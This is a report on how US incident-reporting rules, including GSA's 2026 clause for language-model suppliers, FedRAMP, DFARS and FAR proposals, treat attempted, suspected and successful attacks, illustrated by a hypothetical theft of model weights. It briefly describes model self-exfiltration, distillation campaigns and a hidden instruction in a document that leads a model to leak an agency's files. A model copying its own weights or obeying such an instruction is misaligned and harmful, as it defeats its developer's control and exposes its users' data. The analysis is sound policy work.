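# Reportable Security Incidents: How Disclosure Rules Treat Attempted, Suspected and Successful Attacks

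## How a reporting rule sorts attempted, suspected and successful attacks

Cyber incident reporting rules require an organisation to tell a regulator, a customer or the public about certain attacks on its computers. The United States has no common rule. As of September 2023, it had 45 federal requirements across 22 agencies, according to a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) report cited in P'ng (2025), *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace*. Their deadlines range from one hour to 60 days, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, a legal summary of the same report. Legislators have since begun to write rules for companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. All these rules differ in how they treat attacks that failed and attacks that are suspected but not yet proved.

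### One intrusion, stage by stage

A hypothetical company trains a large language model and sells access to it. Its most valuable file contains the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

On Monday an attacker's software tries several thousand passwords on staff accounts, and the login system rejects every one. On Tuesday night someone enters the correct password for an engineer's account from a country where the engineer has never worked. The system lets the person in and raises an authentication alert, an automatic warning that a login looks suspicious. The analyst on duty assumes the engineer is travelling and does not investigate, but the engineer is at home. On Wednesday the intruder reads internal documents and finds the server that stores the weights. On Thursday the intruder starts sending the weight file to an outside machine, and a control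 on outgoing traffic cuts the connection before any usable part has left. The company shuts the account, but the intruder has already taken over a second one, and on Saturday copies out the whole file by a route that the control does not monitor.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Its first example is a user's attempt to log in. Everything in this story is therefore an event, including the engineer's ordinary login on Monday morning and each of the attacker's rejected guesses. The burst of guesses as a whole also fits a narrower category, because NIST's glossary lists "too many attempts to login" among events that attempt to violate a system's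 security policy.

An alert is one or more of those events that software has selected for a person to review. An alert about a login is evidence about the login, but it doesn't establish who typed the password. Nelson and colleagues warn that anomalies may have benign or malicious causes, and that there are so many raw events that they need filtering before anyone reads them.

An incident starts when someone declares that the facts meet a set of criteria. The NIST guide recommends applying the criteria to "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, so a company may declare an incident before it is sure one has occurred. The guide's definition covers imminent danger to information as well as actual damage. One of its examples is an attacker who obtains administrator credentials at a software provider, which puts customers' data at risk. The security practitioner Miessler, in *The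 Difference Between Events, Alerts, and Incidents*, uses "incident" only for things that affect the business. The company has an incident under NIST's definition by Wednesday at the latest, but it could still dispute that under Miessler's.

Reportable incidents are a smaller class still. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (U.S. Code, *Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2022), a company must report an incident only if it is "substantial" and also meets criteria set by the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A company can therefore have a real incident that it doesn't have to report.

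### What the attacker achieved, what the defender knows, what harm followed

"Attempted" and "successful" describe what the attacker achieved, while "suspected" describes what the defender knows, and its opposite is "confirmed". How much harm the attack caused is separate from both. Everyday speech mistakenly puts "attempted", "suspected" and "successful" on a single scale, with "suspected" somewhere in the middle, and this mistake has consequences for anybody drafting a rule.

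When the alert reached the analyst on Tuesday night, the attacker was already inside a working account. A suspected attack of this sort has succeeded, but the company has not yet proved it. By contrast, the logs confirm Monday's attack, but every guess failed.

A long time can pass between an attack succeeding and anyone proving that it did. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members about this delay. According to its *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), an incident may be detected well after it first occurs, the extent of the damage may not be obvious if no service goes down, and an attacker may take steps to hide it.

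Whether an attack succeeded also depends on which of the attacker's goals is being considered. In Thursday's blocked transfer, someone who had already gained unauthorised access tried to steal the weights and failed. Many people would call this a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused a compromise or harm but did not. The term fits the attempted theft but not the intrusion, because the network had already been compromised. A rule about unauthorised access would therefore have applied since Tuesday, while a rule about stolen weights would not yet apply.

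Saturday's theft leaves the original file in place, so the service keeps running, customers notice nothing and revenue doesn't fall. The harm comes when somebody uses the copy, possibly where the company can't see it. A failed attack, however, can do some damage itself, for instance if thousands of wrong password guesses lock staff out of their accounts.

| Stage | What the attacker has achieved | What the company knows that day | Harm so far |
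|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: blocked guesses | Nothing | An attack took place and failed | None, or locked accounts |
| Tuesday: alert on a valid account | Entry to one account | A login looks odd | None visible |
| Wednesday: intruder inside | Internal documents, location of the weights | No more than on Tuesday | Loss of confidential documents |
| Thursday: blocked transfer | Access, but no weights | An intruder got in and tried to take the weights | Documents lost, cost of the response |
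| Saturday: completed copy | The whole weight file | Nothing new | None visible, though control of the model has gone |

The company knows least on the day it loses most.

### Model weights, exfiltration and distillation

Training a frontier model takes data, engineering and a great deal of computing power, and it produces the model's weights. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since overtaken. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to generate answers, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture contains much less information than the weights and is harder to keep secret, and a thief might be able to infer it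 from them.

Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control. It is called self-exfiltration when the model itself does the copying. In either case, the developer cannot recall the copy or invalidate it the way a company can change leaked passwords, and whoever holds it can duplicate it at will. The developer's filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on its own service, so they do not apply to the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked", and cites press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

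Frontier model weights take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A well-equipped developer could therefore detect and record a blocked transfer like Thursday's, and a rule could require the developer to report it.

Distillation is another way to take a model's abilities, without a break-in. The copier sends the stronger model large numbers of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Developers routinely do this to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, distilled its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own findings, which it says rest on IP addresses, request metadata and, in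 some cases, corroboration from industry partners. Coverage in Fortune (2026) raised the question of where industry standard practice begins.

In a distillation campaign, the copier ends up with another model that has some of the original's abilities, without taking any weight files. A single query looks harmless, and Anthropic describes detecting the campaigns by their volume, repetition and coordination across accounts. The copying has no clear end point, so the labels "attempted" and "successful" are hard to apply. A duty to report only unauthorised access to weights would not cover such a campaign, however large it grew.

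### The parts of a reporting rule

A reporting rule must specify who reports, which assets it protects, which outcomes count, what degree of belief is enough, how severe the incident must be, when the reporting period begins and who receives the report. These choices are largely independent, so two rules with nearly identical definitions of an incident can treat the same events differently.

The first two sort many incidents before anyone looks at the attack. A banking rule does not bind an AI developer that is not a bank. P'ng notes that all fifty US states require notice to individuals when a breach exposes their personally identifiable information. The theft of model weights alone would probably not trigger such a law. Drafters can also limit a rule to assets in a certain condition. The model definition that DHS proposed in 2023 leaves out breaches of adequately encrypted data, as the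 law firm Skadden explains in *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023).

A regulator can require banks to report attempted attacks on one system but only successful attacks on another. The FSB gives an example from Hong Kong, where the monetary authority generally expects banks to report attacks on wholesale payment instructions whether or not they succeed. For online banking, it looks for successful logins to customer accounts or unauthorised transactions.

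A reporting rule also sets how sure the victim must be that an incident occurred, which is separate from whether the attack must have succeeded. Hong Kong's rules extend to "suspected or confirmed" attacks that may cause certain losses, and the DHS proposal would keep an incident reportable while the victim is still investigating it. A US securities regulation requires designated market systems to give notice once responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred. None of these wordings changes the outcome required for reporting, so a rule can cover suspected thefts but exclude failed ones.

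Severity thresholds filter incidents by their consequences. The EU payments scheme that the FSB describes classed an incident as major if it met one criterion at a higher level, such as more than 50,000 customers affected, or three at a lower level. Such criteria suit an outage better than the secret copying of a weight file, which interrupts no payments and may affect no identifiable customer. Any estimate of the money lost would also be close to a guess.

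A trigger starts the reporting clock, and the FSB distinguishes triggers based on occurrence, detection and crossing a threshold of harm. Suppose the copy in the story finishes at noon on Saturday, the company notices strange traffic at noon on Monday, and it confirms at noon on Friday that the weights were stolen. With a 72-hour limit, the report is due on Tuesday under an occurrence trigger, on Thursday under a detection trigger, and the following Monday under a threshold trigger that requires proof. The first two deadlines fall before the company knows what it has lost, so a report that meets either one can only describe a suspected theft.

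Some regulators also cover incidents that are likely to cross the reporting threshold. The European Central Bank's two-hour limit, for example, starts when an incident crosses the threshold or when the bank can reasonably assume it will, whichever comes first. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also recommends reporting in phases, with a minimal first notice followed by updates, and letting firms downgrade an incident if the suspicion proves unfounded. A firm then risks much less by reporting on suspicion.

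### Agency, customer, public

The purpose of a report depends on its recipient, the last part of the rule. A confidential report lets an agency help the victim, pursue the attacker or warn others. A notice to a customer lets the customer protect its own data and systems. Public disclosure informs everybody, including investors and competitors. Nelson and colleagues distinguish formal notification, public communication and the sharing of threat information between organisations, which is usually voluntary. Anthropic's post on distillation was public communication that no reporting deadline appears to have required. The company said it was also sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.

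Victims care greatly whether they are being asked to report to an agency or to disclose publicly. P'ng reports a consensus among US agencies that organisations under-report, often because they fear that their disclosures will become public and hurt their reputation. When the FBI obtained the Hive ransomware group's victim list, it found that only about 20 per cent of the victims had gone to law enforcement. US securities rules require public disclosure only when an incident is material, so more reports to agencies need not lead to more public disclosure.

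One attack can trigger several of these duties at once. The FSB examined the case of a large international bank and found that, in the first 72 hours, the bank would have to speak to at least five authorities, send 7 to 13 written reports and fill in 12 to 14 initial forms. The same small team would be trying to contain the attack at the same time.

Governments can also receive reports as customers. The US Department of Defense has required its contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery under a 2013 rule. A procurement rule like this covers a supplier because it sells to the state, whatever its sector, so an AI developer can become subject to it by signing a contract.

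## The GSA clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which US agencies buy commercial products and services. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for suppliers of large language models, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. GSA published drafts in March and June and issued the final text on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Every version gives the supplier 72 hours from discovery to report a security incident, but each revision changed which incidents the supplier must report.

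The definition of an incident in both drafts comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs information security at federal agencies.

### What FISMA counts as an incident

FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, reprints the definition in *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*. An occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two tests. Under the jeopardy test, it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a computer system. Under the violation test, it is "a violation or imminent threat of violation" of the law or of an organisation's rules on security or acceptable use.

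To jeopardise information is to put it in danger, so an incident does not require damage. An intruder who enters an account and reads nothing has still caused one. "Imminently" extends the test to danger that is near but not yet present, as in NIST's example of stolen administrator credentials. Thursday's blocked transfer in the hypothetical intrusion described earlier easily qualifies, because the intruder already had access to confidential documents and was trying to take the weights.

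Monday's rejected password guesses are harder to classify. They might create an imminent danger if they came from a leaked list of the staff's real passwords, but not if they were random and the accounts also required a hardware key. If the guesses lock people out of their accounts, they damage availability, so the attack meets the test whatever the attacker intended.

The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes activity that somebody had the right to carry out, such as a penetration test that the company commissioned. It still covers a thief who uses a valid password, because the password doesn't give the thief permission. An insider may act with or without authority, as when an engineer is allowed to open the weight file at work but not to copy it to a laptop at home.

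The violation test covers many more failed attacks because it doesn't require danger. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes attempts, so a hostile login attempt may break the law even if it had no chance of working. NIST's glossary also treats a burst of login attempts as an attempt to violate security policy. Under a literal reading, any automated password guessing on a company's login page is an incident.

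The phrase "acceptable use policies" could widen the test further for an AI company. A user who asks a model to write malware may be breaching the developer's usage policy, and so may a competitor who distils the model. Nothing in the wording excludes a vendor's terms for its customers, although the phrase more naturally describes an organisation's rules for people using its own systems, and Congress passed the law years before anyone sold chatbots to agencies.

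Neither test covers suspected incidents. FISMA defines what an incident is, so a rule that borrows the definition has to add what a company must do when it doesn't yet know whether an incident has occurred.

### From "confirmed or suspected" to "any"

GSA added those words in March. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required notice of "any confirmed or suspected incident" as FISMA defines the term. Suppliers had to notify the contracting officer, who manages the contract, and any other contacts the government had named. The sentence did not limit the duty to incidents involving government data or the AI system the agency was buying, so read literally, it obliged a supplier to report a suspected break-in at its payroll system.

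GSA published the second draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (Federal Register, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, quotes the new reporting duty in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The duty covers "any incident", again as FISMA defines it, "affecting any contractors, including Third-party entities, handling Government Data". Mondaq quotes the same trigger. Government Data means, roughly, what the government puts into the model and what the model produces.

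Because the clause no longer says "confirmed or suspected", a supplier could argue that the 72 hours begin only once it has established that an incident took place. A strange login on Tuesday would then start an investigation but not the reporting clock. An agency could answer that "any incident" is the widest wording available, and that "imminently" in FISMA already covers uncertain cases. The second argument is weak because "imminently" describes how close a danger is, not how strong the evidence for it is. Doubt about whether Tuesday's login was an intrusion doesn't make it an imminent one.

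Neither draft made clear what "discovery" meant. It could be the moment when software raises an alert, an analyst reads the alert, or somebody concludes that an attacker was responsible. The ambiguity mattered more in the June draft, where it could determine whether a report was due at all. Under the March draft, an analyst who found the login suspicious had discovered a suspected incident.

The June draft was still broad in another way, because "Handling Government Data" describes the contractors and the incident itself did not have to involve the data. Mondaq points out that a supplier might have had to report supply-chain incidents that had no direct impact on government information.

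### What the supplier owed after the first notice

Under the March draft, the supplier's first notice had to cover the nature of the incident, the data potentially affected, the immediate fixes, the timeline for resolving it and the steps to prevent a repeat, but only as far as the supplier knew them. The supplier then had to send daily status updates until it resolved the incident. This is a modest burden for a confirmed theft, but a suspicion can stay open for weeks while investigators go through logs, and the supplier would have had to update the government every day even if it still didn't know whether the suspicion was correct.

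Both drafts also required the supplier to preserve logs, forensic images (exact copies of a computer's storage) and other evidence for at least 90 days, so that law enforcement could follow up. This duty applied only to a security incident "involving Government Data", which made it narrower than the duty to report. The 90 days ran from the incident, not its discovery, so a supplier that found an intrusion four months late could already have deleted the evidence without breaching the rule.

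The March draft put CISA's incident form in the same sentence as the 72-hour limit. The June draft listed the form separately, with no deadline. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the final clause's 72-hour notice and daily updates but mentions neither the form nor the 90-day rule, so it is unclear whether GSA kept them.

In March, FedRAMP's incident procedures overrode the contract wherever the two conflicted. In June, GSA limited this rule to systems that must have a FedRAMP authorisation. A supplier therefore also needed to know FedRAMP's procedures, which FedRAMP was then rewriting.

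### FedRAMP moves from "suspected" to "likely"

Under FedRAMP's older procedures, a cloud provider had to report any incident, "suspected or confirmed", that caused an actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider had one hour from identifying the incident to report it, however minor it was, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026).

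FedRAMP acknowledged in its April proposal that most certified providers "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident", and blamed procedures that were broad and often unclear. *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026), published in June, repeated that most providers had not followed the procedures properly. This is evidence of how a very broad duty works in practice, but it doesn't show that the word "suspected" caused the underreporting. The one-hour deadline and FedRAMP's inconsistent enforcement could explain it equally well.

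The replacement is in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, part of its Consolidated Rules for 2026. A provider must promptly evaluate each incident and report it if it affects, or is "likely to affect", the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Outages alone no longer require a report, and the April proposal moved them to public status pages. Suspicion alone no longer requires one either, although the provider doesn't need proof. Read literally, "likely" applies to the effect on the data, not to whether an attack occurred. But in April FedRAMP summed up its aim as reporting on "likely or confirmed incidents", so it probably meant the word to cover both.

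The deadlines now depend on how sensitive the service is and how badly the incident could hurt agencies, rated from N1 to N5. Providers of Class D services, the most sensitive, must first report an incident rated N3 or above within 15 minutes and a lower-rated one within an hour. Class C providers have an hour for N3 or above, 24 hours for N2 and one business day for N1. The Class B limits are six hours and one business day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) contrasts these tiers with the uniform deadline they replaced.

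FedRAMP starts the clock on these limits only after the provider has decided that the incident is reportable. A provider that then fails to rate the incident has to meet the N5 deadline, so it gains nothing by delaying the rating. The only time limit on the earlier decision is "promptly", so any delay over an unusual login would come at that stage. Providers could adopt the rules from 4 July 2026. The rules become mandatory for existing certifications on 1 January 2027, with grace periods after that.

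A provider can satisfy both a 15-minute limit and a 72-hour limit by meeting the shorter one. The two sets of rules differ more seriously over which incidents must be reported. The drafts did not explain whether it was a "conflict" if GSA's rules included an incident that FedRAMP's left out.

### The August comments

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected mainly to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which are requirements on political neutrality, rather than to incident reporting, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Professional Services Council asked for a clearer scope and a phased timeline (PSC, 2026). The trade association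 ACT (2026) wanted the clause to depend on the amount and sensitivity of the government data a model would process.

The Coalition objected that the clause's incident reporting requirement duplicated existing duties, including the Defense Department's 72-hour rule, FedRAMP's monitoring requirements and agencies' own privacy procedures. Because one incident could require several notices to different officials on different timelines, the Coalition asked for a single harmonised trigger. It also objected that GSA had borrowed a general cybersecurity definition instead of defining an incident specific to AI. Contractors would lack guidance on what to report, it argued, and contracting officers would have no consistent standard for judging them.

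The complaint about duplication is a better argument about burden than the request for an AI category, because a new category would add a reporting trigger unless it replaced an old one. FISMA also covers much of what people would call an AI incident. If a hidden instruction in a document causes a model to send an agency's files to an outsider, the files have lost their confidentiality, whether the attacker used words or malware. There is a gap for harms that are hard to describe as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as large-scale distillation through accounts that the supplier itself opened. The Coalition asked for criteria suited to "the risks unique to LLM-enabled systems" but did not list those risks.

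The Coalition also criticised a separate duty to report "any known non-adherence to this clause" within 72 hours, because it covered trivial lapses in paperwork.

### The clause in force

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published acquisition regulation before formally amending it. Will describes the deviation as policy until GSA withdraws it or codifies it through rulemaking, with another round of public comment. The deviation took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, expected GSA to add the clause to its largest group of standing contracts on 6 November.

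The clause now applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the agency is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A contractor's internal use of a chatbot is generally not covered. According to the wording that Mondaq quotes, the supplier must report an incident that affects the model used for the contract and "may affect" government data by exposing it, altering it or making it unavailable.

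This wording excludes the payroll break-in and most supply-chain incidents, and it doesn't restore the word "suspected". "May affect" covers uncertainty about what an incident did to the data, but a supplier could still insist on establishing that an incident occurred before reporting it. According to MeriTalk, a supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of "obtaining actual knowledge" of it, whereas the clock for security incidents runs from discovery. Drafters who use different terms in adjoining duties usually intend different meanings, so discovery may require less than actual knowledge, which would help an agency. However, GSA included "suspected" in its first draft and then removed it, which weakens that reading.

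GSA partly accepted the complaint about duplication. For systems with FedRAMP authorisation, a report made under FedRAMP, CISA or other federal cyber rules now satisfies the clause if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time. This helps only when another rule already requires a report. The clause's threshold, "may affect", is lower than FedRAMP's "likely to affect", and the clause also covers availability, which FedRAMP doesn't. A supplier can therefore have to report an incident to GSA that it wouldn't have to report under FedRAMP.

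| Rule | Incidents that count | Suspected incidents | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Any FISMA incident | Included by name | 72 hours from discovery |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Any FISMA incident affecting a contractor that handles government data | Not mentioned | 72 hours from discovery |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Incidents affecting the contract's model that may affect government data | Uncertain effects included; uncertain incidents unclear | 72 hours from discovery |
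| FedRAMP, older procedures | Actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Included by name | One hour from identification |
| FedRAMP, 2026 rules | Incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data | Likely effects included | 15 minutes to one business day after evaluation |

### Two login alerts

Suppose an agency's staff use a supplier's chatbot, and an attacker's software tries thousands of passwords on their accounts. The login system rejects them all. This is an incident under FISMA's violation test, so on a literal reading the March draft required a notice, the CISA form and daily updates until the matter was resolved. Because automated guessing against a public login page rarely stops, the updates might never have ended. Under the June draft, the supplier could have argued that rejected guesses don't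 affect anyone. The final clause more clearly requires no report, because the guesses never reached the model or the data. FedRAMP's new rules lead to the same result.

If an attacker's password guesses lock two hundred officials out of their accounts for an afternoon, the supplier would probably have to notify GSA even though the attacker never got in, because officials who can't reach their data have suffered a loss of availability. The supplier would not have to report the lockout under FedRAMP's new rules, since no data leaked or changed.

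Suppose that on Tuesday night the system accepts the correct password for an official's account from a country where the official has never worked, and raises an alert. Under the March draft, an analyst who found this suspicious would have discovered a suspected incident, and notice would have been due by Friday night. In the hypothetical intrusion, the attacker copied the weights on Saturday, so the government would have heard of the break-in before the worst harm occurred.

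Under the final clause, the supplier has to work out whether it has discovered anything, because it doesn't yet know that the login was hostile. A hostile login may affect confidentiality, since the account contains the official's questions and the model's answers. The June draft also listed user account information itself as Government Data, so a hostile login would have put some government data at risk even before the intruder opened a conversation.

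The supplier can resolve this by asking the official. If she is travelling, the login was an ordinary event. If she was asleep at home, the supplier has discovered an incident by the end of the call at the latest, and has 72 hours from then to report it. But if an analyst assumes that she is travelling and closes the alert without calling, as the analyst in the story did, the supplier can argue that it discovered nothing on Tuesday. A rule that includes suspected incidents would make that argument much harder, but it would also produce many reports of ordinary logins by officials on holiday.

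The contractor often resells or builds on a model that another company runs, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that such a contractor may depend on the model's provider to learn of security incidents. If the provider sees the login on Tuesday and tells the contractor the following Monday, the contractor can say that its 72 hours began on Monday. The clause requires the contractor to pass relevant duties down to subcontractors that handle government data, so the contractor has good reason to write a much shorter deadline into those subcontracts.

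### Stolen weights and untouched data

Someone could steal a supplier's model weights without reading any government prompts or answers. The theft would still be an incident under FISMA, because weights are information and copying them destroys their confidentiality. The March draft would have required a report of even a suspected theft. The June draft probably would have required a report of a confirmed theft, because the victim would be a contractor that handles government data.

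The final clause probably doesn't require suppliers to report the loss of a model's weights alone. Government Data consists of the government's inputs and the model's outputs, not the weights, and MeriTalk reports that suppliers keep ownership of their underlying models. Losing only the weights therefore doesn't affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything the clause protects.

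The supplier might have to report the break-in anyway. An intruder who reached the weight server may also have been able to reach stored conversations, and until the supplier can rule that out, the intrusion "may affect" government data. The report would then be about the conversations, and the supplier could describe the data potentially affected, as the March draft required, without mentioning the weights.

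The clause is harder to apply to a model customised for an agency. The government owns such custom work, but the clause treats it separately from Government Data. If the supplier had permission to train the model on agency documents, the weights might reproduce parts of them, and a theft could expose those documents. Without such training, the theft might not trigger the reporting requirement, even though the government owns the model.

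The clause applies more clearly to an attacker who alters the weights than to one who copies them. Altered weights can change the model's answers to officials. Those answers are Government Data, so the tampering threatens their integrity and the supplier must report it. Copying the weights does not threaten the answers' integrity because it leaves them unchanged.

This follows from a choice to protect the customer's data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued in the summer that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", which Will quotes when discussing subcontractors' duties. GSA adopted that principle for subcontractors, and the incident trigger now works in much the same way. This is coherent for an agency that mainly wants to protect its own documents. GSA also did not take up the Coalition's request in a way that would have covered weights. Wiley's list of notable new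 definitions includes "Fully Open Model" and "Open-Weight Model" but no definition of an AI incident.

An agency has some reason to want to know about a theft of model weights, even if its documents are safe. Anyone who has the stolen weights can test attacks on the copy for as long as they like, without the supplier seeing, and then use the successful ones against the model that officials still rely on. An agency could therefore argue that the theft "may affect" government data. The supplier could reply that this is a risk of a future incident, which it would report if it happened.

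## Defence and governmentwide contractor rules

GSA's clause protects the customer's data, while the Defense Department's older clause also protects the contractor's computers that hold the data. A defense contractor may therefore have to report an attack in which nobody took anything. The department's clause is part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its additions to the governmentwide purchasing rules, and the current text is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). Two proposed rules would extend reporting duties to contractors across the government, and they treat suspected incidents very differently.

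### What the Defense Department counts as a cyber incident

Under the clause, what somebody does over a computer network is a cyber incident if it "result[s] in" a "compromise", or if it has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the data stored there.

The clause defines a compromise as either the disclosure of information to unauthorised people or a violation of a system's security policy in which an unauthorised disclosure, change, loss or copying of information "may have occurred". A contractor that finds an intruder in its network therefore can't delay reporting until it learns whether the intruder took any files. The violation itself must have happened, however, and an analyst looking at Tuesday's strange login in the hypothetical intrusion doesn't yet know whether it has.

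Read strictly, the phrase "potentially adverse effect" covers only attacks that had some effect on the system, though the harm may be uncertain, because "potentially" qualifies "adverse" and not "effect". A new administrator account on a server is such an effect even if nobody has used it yet, but a rejected password leaves only a line in a log. An official could read the phrase more loosely, to cover any attack that might have done harm, even if it failed. Almost every hostile login attempt would then count, but the words "result in" make this reading hard to defend. The phrase goes back at least to an interim rule, the Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015). Its subtitle begins "Network Penetration Reporting", which also suggests a focus on attackers who got in.

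A contractor must report a cyber incident only if it affects one of three things:

- a "covered contractor information system", meaning an unclassified system that holds covered defense information;
- the covered defense information on that system;
- the contractor's ability to provide support that the government has designated as operationally critical, such as airlift.

Covered defense information includes technical information that has a military or space use and to which the government controls access, as well as other sensitive categories listed in a government registry. The department may have supplied the information, or the contractor may have developed, used or stored it for the contract. An amendment in the Federal Register (2016) exempts contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items from the clause, so an AI developer that sells the department only a standard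 product may never have to accept the clause.

The contractor has 72 hours after discovering an incident to report it through a department website. Filing requires a department-approved digital certificate, so a company without one loses part of its 72 hours applying for it. The contractor must also search for evidence of compromise on the affected system and any others on its network that the attacker may have entered. It must submit any malware it isolates and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after submitting the report. GSA's drafts counted the 90 days from the incident.

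In July 2026 the department suspended a plan to have outside assessors certify contractors' security. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), the department's memo confirmed that the requirements of 252.204-7012 remain in effect.

### When a failed intrusion is reportable

Suppose a company makes parts for a military drone and keeps the design drawings, marked as controlled, on one server. An attacker tries five thousand passwords on the server's login page, and the server rejects them all. On the strict reading, the company has nothing to report. But if the guesses lock its engineers out for a day, the attacker has had an adverse effect on a covered system without getting in, and the company must report the incident.

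The next attempt is an email carrying malware. If a filter deletes the email before it reaches the protected system, the company again has nothing to report. If an engineer opens the attachment and the malware installs itself on the server, the attack probably becomes reportable, even if security software isolates the malware before it can contact its operator. The malware's presence on the server is a potentially adverse effect, although the attacker got no drawings.

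The attacker then logs in with a stolen password, opens the folder of drawings and starts to copy them, but a control on outgoing traffic stops the transfer. The theft has failed, but the company must still report the intrusion because the attacker may have read the drawings on screen. If the attacker had reached only the canteen's ordering system, which is on a separate network with no defence information, the clause would not require a report.

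An employee who carries printed drawings out of the building falls outside the definition altogether, because the employee didn't act through a computer network.

### The 2023 proposal and incidents that "may have occurred"

In October 2023, DoD, GSA and NASA, which issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the governmentwide purchasing rules, proposed a much wider duty. Their proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), or FAR Case 2021-017, would carry out part of a May 2021 executive order by President Biden. It cites the attacks on SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Colonial Pipeline as the reason for acting.

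The proposal defines a security incident as the "actual or potential occurrence" of any of three things: an event that meets the FISMA tests of jeopardy or violation, malicious software discovered on an information system, or the transfer of classified or controlled information to a system without the right accreditation. FISMA already covers imminent threats of a policy violation, so adding "potential" would, read literally, require a contractor to report that an imminent threat might exist. The definition would cover Monday's rejected guesses, and perhaps a malicious attachment that a filter quarantined on the company's mail server.

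Contractors would have to "immediately and thoroughly investigate all indicators" that an incident may have occurred. They would have to report to CISA within eight hours of discovering that an incident "may have occurred", then send updates every 72 hours until somebody had removed the cause or repaired the damage. These duties would therefore cover suspected incidents, which the DFARS clause does not clearly cover. An authentication alert is an indicator, so the analyst on Tuesday night could not have just assumed that the engineer was travelling. If the analyst had found the login suspicious, CISA would have received a report by Wednesday morning, three days before the attacker copied the weights.

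A contractor would also have to keep records, including authentication logs, for 12 months in active storage and another six in active or cheaper storage. An investigator who discovered the theft months later could still go back to the first login. CISA, the FBI and the contracting agency could demand access to the records and the contractor's systems, and the contractor would have 96 hours to respond.

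DoD, GSA, and NASA argued that even an incomplete early report gives the government a chance to limit the damage. They also anticipated the objection that such a broad definition would produce false alarms, and asked companies how they would distinguish imminent from actual jeopardy and how this would affect the number of reports about incidents that turned out to be harmless.

A contractor would have a strong reason to report anything doubtful. Every bidder would have to state that it had submitted all the incident reports its existing contracts required, and that they were current, accurate and complete. The proposal also describes compliance as material to payment, which matters under the False Claims Act, a law that penalises companies for obtaining government money by false statements. Since 2022 the government has increasingly used the act against contractors with poor cybersecurity,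 as Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*. A company that dismissed an alert in good faith and later found an intruder would have to consider whether its last bid contained a false statement.

The government's regulatory agenda set a September 2026 target for the final rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026). The agencies had not published it when Morgan Lewis wrote that month, and no final rule had appeared in news coverage by early October. Morgan Lewis warns that the final rule may differ from the proposal, so the definition could still change.

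### Controlled unclassified information

The other governmentwide rule would protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret. Starks cites Social Security numbers and details that could expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure as examples. Defence contractors that handle CUI already report under DFARS. The new rule would create a common duty for contractors that work for civilian agencies.

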